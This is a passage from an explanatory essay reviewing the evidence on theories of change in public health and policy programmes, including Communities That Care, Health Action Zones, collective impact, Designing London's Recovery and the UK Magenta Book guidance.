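A trial of Communities That Care comes closer to testing whether a planning method improves results. In this American system, a local coalition surveys young people, identifies the factors that put them at risk of drug use and delinquency, and chooses programmes already shown to reduce those factors. Researchers randomly assigned 24 small towns to use the system or carry on as before, and followed about 4,400 children from age ten or eleven.

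By about 14, children in the towns that used it were roughly a third less likely than children in the other towns to have started smoking or drinking. By the end of secondary school, they were still more likely never to have started, but recent use of alcohol and tobacco was about the same in both groups of towns.

The coalitions also received training, money and a list of tested programmes, so the planning may not be the only reason for their results. Breuer and colleagues included a paper on this system in their review and found that the paper mentioned its theory of change only in the abstract and briefly in the discussion.

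A funder could isolate the effect of a theory of change by offering 24 districts the same money and the same choice of services. Half, chosen at random, would write a theory of change, and the rest would spend the same number of days on ordinary planning. Researchers would then compare the plans, what staff delivered and what happened to patients. If only the plans differed, funders could run far fewer theory-of-change workshops.

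### What the Medical Research Council asks for

The Medical Research Council, a public funder of medical research in Britain, publishes guidance on interventions with several interacting parts. Moore and colleagues say the 2008 version substantially influenced the design, funding and reporting of public health studies. They also saw researchers rushing into expensive evaluations of programmes that nobody had properly developed.

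The current version dates from 2021. Luna Pinzon and colleagues summarise its four stages: developing or choosing an intervention, testing whether it is feasible, evaluating it, and putting it into use. At each stage, researchers should:

- consider the context
- develop, refine and test a programme theory
- involve the people with a stake in the result
- identify the main uncertainties
- refine the intervention
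- consider whether the benefits justify the costs.

A programme theory explains how an intervention should produce its effects and under what conditions, so a theory of change with its assumptions written down would meet the requirement. *Developing a Theory of Change for a Digital Youth Mental Health Service* describes the guidance as recommending either a theory of change or a programme logic. A diagram alone would not be enough, because researchers must keep testing and revising the theory.

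The guidance also supports asking more than whether an intervention works on average. Researchers may ask how it works, for whom, and how it changes the system around it. Moore and colleagues had already warned that no evaluation can study a whole system, and said that none needs to. They suggested using knowledge of the system to choose the most important uncertainties and to decide how long to follow people up. The WHO STOPS obesity trial shows why the length of follow-up matters, because it would have looked like a success if it had ended after two years.

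Luna Pinzon and colleagues find the guidance too theoretical to guide an evaluation from start to finish. The guidance also draws on expert consultation rather than a comparison of programmes with and without a programme theory. Health researchers applying for grants in Britain have good reason to include a programme theory, but the guidance doesn't prove that patients will benefit.

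## The record in public policy

Public policy has the longest record of partners trying to share a theory of change, mainly in programmes for poor areas, where bad housing, crime, ill health and unemployment make one another worse. Few of these programmes had a good comparison group, so there is better evidence on whether partners can agree on a theory than on whether agreeing on one helps people.

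### Neighbourhood initiatives in the United States

Weiss and others adapted the method for comprehensive community initiatives, which spread through American cities from the late 1980s, mostly with foundation money. In 2010 the Aspen Institute published a review of 48 such efforts. Many had improved local services or housing, and people who took part in their programmes often benefited, but hardly any could show that poverty had fallen across a whole neighbourhood.

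One reason is that the budgets were small. The hypothetical foundation described by Connell and Kubisch would spend at most $500,000 a year. In a neighbourhood of 10,000 people, that is at most $50 per person a year, which doesn't pay for much job training. Partners who worked backwards from "less poverty" should have noticed this, but first they had to work out how many people needed to find work and what that would cost. People found these middle steps the hardest to specify.

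### Health Action Zones

In 1998 and 1999 the British government set up 26 Health Action Zones in England, covering about 13 million people. In each zone the health service, local councils, charities and others were to work together to reduce health inequalities. The national evaluators decided to use theories of change. Sullivan, Barnes and Matka (2002) pointed out in *Building Collaborative Capacity through `Theories of Change'* that there was little practical experience to guide them.

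The evaluators had the same difficulty as the Americans. Most zones could describe their problems and long-term goals, but few could say what their projects would change in between, or by when. The partners also had different ideas of success. Sullivan, Judge and Sewel, in *'In the eye of the beholder'*, note that national policymakers, local staff and others saw the impact of the zones differently. For example, a minister might look for fewer deaths from heart disease, while a local manager might be proud that the council and the hospital had begun to share information. A theory of change could include both, with one leading to the other, but someone would have to explain how sharing information reduces deaths from heart disease.

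The zones were supposed to last seven years, but ministers soon turned their attention to hospital treatment, and the zones had largely disappeared by 2003. Health showed little sign of having improved faster in them than elsewhere. The zones were a poor test of the method, because five years is too short for most measures against heart disease or cancer to affect death rates, and many zones never had a complete theory to follow.

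### Who owns the theory

Early advocates of theories of change expected everyone affected by a programme to help develop the theory, agree to it and check progress against it. Sullivan and Stewart (2006), in *Who Owns the Theory of Change?*, call this "total ownership". It was supposed to help evaluators as well as partners, because a claim that the programme contributed to a result is stronger if the partners agreed on the theory beforehand.

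Sullivan and Stewart looked at the evaluations of Health Action Zones and two other English programmes, New Deal for Communities and Local Strategic Partnerships. They questioned whether total ownership is realistic in England and proposed four alternatives. For each alternative, the table gives a plain reading of its name and a weakness a planner might expect.

| Ownership | Who mainly holds the theory | Likely weakness |
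|---|---|---|
| Elite | Senior people in the partner organisations | Front-line staff have never heard of it |
| Evaluator | The researchers who drew it up | Partners ignore it when they make decisions |
| Principal | Whoever commissioned the programme | Partners agree to it to get the money |
| Community | Local residents | Agencies with the money and powers may not act on it |

New Deal for Communities probably came closest to community ownership. It gave 39 poor neighbourhoods about £50 million each over ten years, and residents sat on the boards that spent it. Residents' satisfaction with their area rose more than in similar places, but the programme did much less for employment and school results. A residents' board can improve street cleaning and park lighting, but it has little influence over local employers.

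An evaluator's case is weaker when few partners own the theory of change. If the evaluators wrote the theory themselves, its success shows that they predicted well, but not that the partners were following a plan. Still, it seems unnecessary for every partner to own the whole theory, because a bus company doesn't need to own a theory about child care. Each partner only needs to own the outcomes it has promised and know who is relying on them.

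### Collective impact

Since 2011 many American and Canadian partnerships have used an approach called collective impact. John Kania and Mark Kramer introduced it in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, and the consulting firm FSG has promoted it with the Aspen Institute. *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues, 2018), the main study of its results, rated how fully 25 partnerships had met each of the approach's five conditions.

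| Condition | What it requires | Partnerships that fully met it, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body (a "backbone") | Staff who support the work, with a clear structure for decisions | 19 |
| Common agenda | A shared goal, a shared view of the problem and a broad strategy | 17 |
| Mutually reinforcing activities | A joint plan that says what each partner will do | 13 |
| Shared measurement | Agreed indicators, and data that partners can act on | Fewer than 10 |
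| Continuous communication | Regular exchange among partners and with the public | Fewer than 10 |

Collective impact sets out how partners should organise themselves, but not why their actions should work. A common agenda can meet every requirement in the table without stating any assumptions. To find out how change had come about in a partnership, Stachowiak and colleagues drafted the theory of change themselves and asked the partnership's coordinator to correct it. The results are therefore evidence about coordinated programmes, and only indirectly about theories of change.

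### The study of 25 partnerships

The researchers received more than 200 submissions, many from partnerships that had nominated themselves. To qualify, a partnership had to be in the United States or Canada, meet at least two of the conditions and have operated for more than three years. They studied 25 partnerships, interviewing two people from each and reading its documents. Twenty could show an improvement for the people or places they served, such as higher graduation rates, less homelessness or more protected green space.

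The researchers then visited eight partnerships and used process tracing, which tests each step in a proposed explanation of a result against rival explanations. In each place they held two focus groups, a two-hour discussion of the causes, and an interview with the partnership's own evaluator. They concluded that collective impact had "undoubtedly contributed" to the improvement in all eight. No other explanation seemed plausible in three of the partnerships, while in the other five they judged that collective impact had been necessary but couldn't explain the result by itself.

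The researchers chose only partnerships that already had a documented improvement, had met all five conditions and had a plausible link between the two, so funders can't use the eight-out-of-eight result to estimate how often collective impact succeeds. The 20 out of 25 is not a success rate either, because partnerships with no results to report had little reason to apply.

The evidence was also weakest for the most important step, from new services and policies to the final improvement. The researchers were very confident that the five conditions had led to early changes, such as more trust and closer collaboration, but less sure that new services and policies had caused the final improvement. They found the evidence for that link convincing in four of the eight places. In three others, something else could have produced the same result, and in one the evidence was inconclusive, which makes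 "undoubtedly" hard to justify there.

Outside trends explain much of the change in at least two places. A coalition in rural Massachusetts reported that teenage drug and alcohol use had fallen, and that state and national trends explained about 80 per cent of the variation in its figures. The remaining 20 per cent covers all local influences, including school programmes that the coalition didn't run.

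Milwaukee was one of the three strongest cases. Its birth rate among girls aged 15 to 17 fell from 52 to 18 per 1,000 between 2006 and 2015. (Stachowiak and colleagues print these figures as percentages, which must be an error.) The national rate fell by about 55 per cent in the same years. At that pace Milwaukee would have reached about 23, so only around five of the 34 fewer births per 1,000 go beyond the national trend. The partnership may well have contributed to those five, which would be a real achievement, but a much smaller one than the full fall of 34.

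### Power, voice and comparison groups

Critics complain that collective impact is a new name for old ideas, that it imposes solutions from above, and that it reproduces unfair power relations. They also argue that the evidence is too weak to justify the money spent on it.

The complaint that collective impact isn't new has some support. The Wallace Foundation's *Building Impact* (2023) reports that 58 of the 100 largest American cities had partnerships between sectors to improve education, and that many of these predated the current enthusiasm for collective impact. Kania and Kramer largely named something cities were already doing, though their five conditions may still be useful.

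The complaint about power is more serious, because none of the five conditions requires the people with the problem to have a say in solving it. A council, a hospital and a foundation could meet all five without inviting any patients. *Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact?*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review by the researchers who ran the study, reports that the promoters responded with additional principles in 2016. Under these principles, partnerships should include community members and prioritise equity, meaning fair treatment and results for disadvantaged groups.

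Only nine of the 25 partnerships made equity, community feedback or giving residents more power a main strategy. Four of the six with weaker coordinating bodies did so, compared with five of the 19 with strong ones. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they fit the critics' fear that well-run partnerships serve their member organisations first. The study's steering committee worried that the eight partnerships chosen for visits paid too little attention to equity, so the researchers added interviews with three others that emphasised it.

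Stachowiak and colleagues accept most of the complaint about evidence. They didn't compare collective impact with any other approach, and they relied mainly on people who knew the work from inside. In their defence, they argue that process tracing makes researchers look for other explanations, as they did in Milwaukee and Massachusetts. This is better than asking partners whether they succeeded, but people inside a programme won't always know what else was changing in their city. Foundations also paid for the study through FSG, and one of the two research firms had coordinated such partnerships itself. The researchers disclosed this, and their contract gave them control of the methods.

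Researchers could compare graduation rates in the cities with an education partnership and in the 42 without one, starting several years before the partnerships began. Cities that form partnerships may be better run anyway, so the earlier data are needed to check whether their schools were already improving faster. If they were, the faster improvement can't be attributed to the partnerships.

### Designing London's Recovery

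Designing London's Recovery shows what can happen to a theory of change after partners have agreed on it. From March 2021 to November 2022, the programme helped teams develop ideas for London after the Covid-19 pandemic, on subjects such as good jobs and high streets. The Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's regional government, ran it with the Design Council, a British design charity, and researchers from University College London. More than 120 teams applied, 20 took part in the first phase, and 11 went on to test their ideas with Londoners.

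*Embedding evaluation into a policy-practice-research partnership using theory of change* (Moore and McLaren, 2025) describes how the partners wrote a theory of change for the programme in three online workshops. The twelve participants were all involved in planning or running the programme. They sorted outcomes under four goals: building capacity and sharing power, changing perceptions, getting ideas adopted, and learning. The projects were too varied to share one result, so the participants deliberately left out results such as more jobs or lower emissions and focused the theory on how the partners would work.

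The partners used the theory at three meetings in late 2021:

- At the first, it reminded them that the teams needed help to explain what their own projects were meant to achieve, so the researchers ran a session on this.
- At the second, they compared progress with the outcomes and saw more clearly that a project could succeed without changing anything beyond itself.
- At the third, four groups each took one part of the theory and asked whether it was still relevant and what evidence there was of progress.

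Some people at the third meeting had not helped write the theory, and they found it "technical and too academic". People found one outcome, a contribution to "health and sustainability goals", both too vague and too specific. The researchers then revised the theory, mainly by making the language plainer.

The meetings stopped in the second phase, after staff changes in all three organisations. New staff wanted to know why the theory didn't mention jobs or the environment, and the researchers had to keep explaining decisions made before those staff arrived. More importantly, the theory didn't affect how the GLA awarded money. One interviewee said projects "were being judged on an old GLA model" instead of on how well they would work together. Another thought the programme had not changed the way the GLA makes policy.

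Moore and McLaren conclude that the theory helped partners to agree on goals and reflect on their work, but that it didn't guide decisions and belonged to the researchers, which Sullivan and Stewart call evaluator ownership. The evidence for the benefits is 13 interviews and the researchers' notes and observations. Most of the interviewees had helped to write or use the theory, and the researchers were assessing a process they had designed. None of the teams helped to write the theory, and there was no similar programme without one for comparison. The unflattering findings are more convincing, because neither the researchers nor their interviewees had much reason to invent them.

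Partners could avoid the main failure by adding the outcomes to the form used to score applications. If collaboration between projects had counted for 30 points out of 100, the people awarding the money would have had to consider it. A one-page note explaining why the theory took its final form would also have spared newcomers some confusion.

### What the British government now advises

The May 2026 edition of the UK Government's *Magenta Book* treats a theory of change as part of the first step in any evaluation. It says the best way to develop one is to work with a wide range of people, including those who will run the programme and those it is meant to help. If that isn't possible, planners should at least test the theory with the most important of them. This standard is more modest and realistic than total ownership.

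The guidance also recommends writing down every reason the steps might not happen, which it calls a negative programme theory. Planners can write a series of models for a large programme and should keep revising the theory as evidence comes in. Departments must register their evaluations, and the guidance encourages them to publish their plans and explain any later changes. Readers can then see whether an evaluator changed the measure of success after seeing the results.

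The guidance lists systems maps as one of several optional tools for working out how a programme should operate. The choice of tool depends partly on how complex the setting is. For complex programmes, a theory of change may need to include feedback loops and the boundaries of the system. A separate guide on complexity (CECAN, 2020) is based on three years of research. CECAN's *Test and Learn* (2026), a set of slides, recommends mapping the system and its organisations early to look for leverage points.

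A new section on programmes for particular places recommends something close to a system-level theory, which links the theories of the individual projects. New housing, for example, may depend on a new railway station. The guidance warns that governments choose places for being unusually weak or promising, so a fair comparison area can be hard to find. One remedy is a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other areas that resembles the chosen place.

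The government's Evaluation Task Force led the revision of the Magenta Book with volunteers from across government, and outside experts reviewed it, according to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). The book is informed opinion about good practice, and nobody has shown that departments that follow it run better programmes.

Its advice on displacement would still have improved many of the older programmes. Suppose a borough reduces the number of people sleeping on its streets by 40, while the number in neighbouring boroughs rises by 25. If those 25 people moved from the first borough, the programme has helped only 15. An evaluator who counted only inside the borough would report 40, and the neighbouring boroughs might then copy the programme and send people back.
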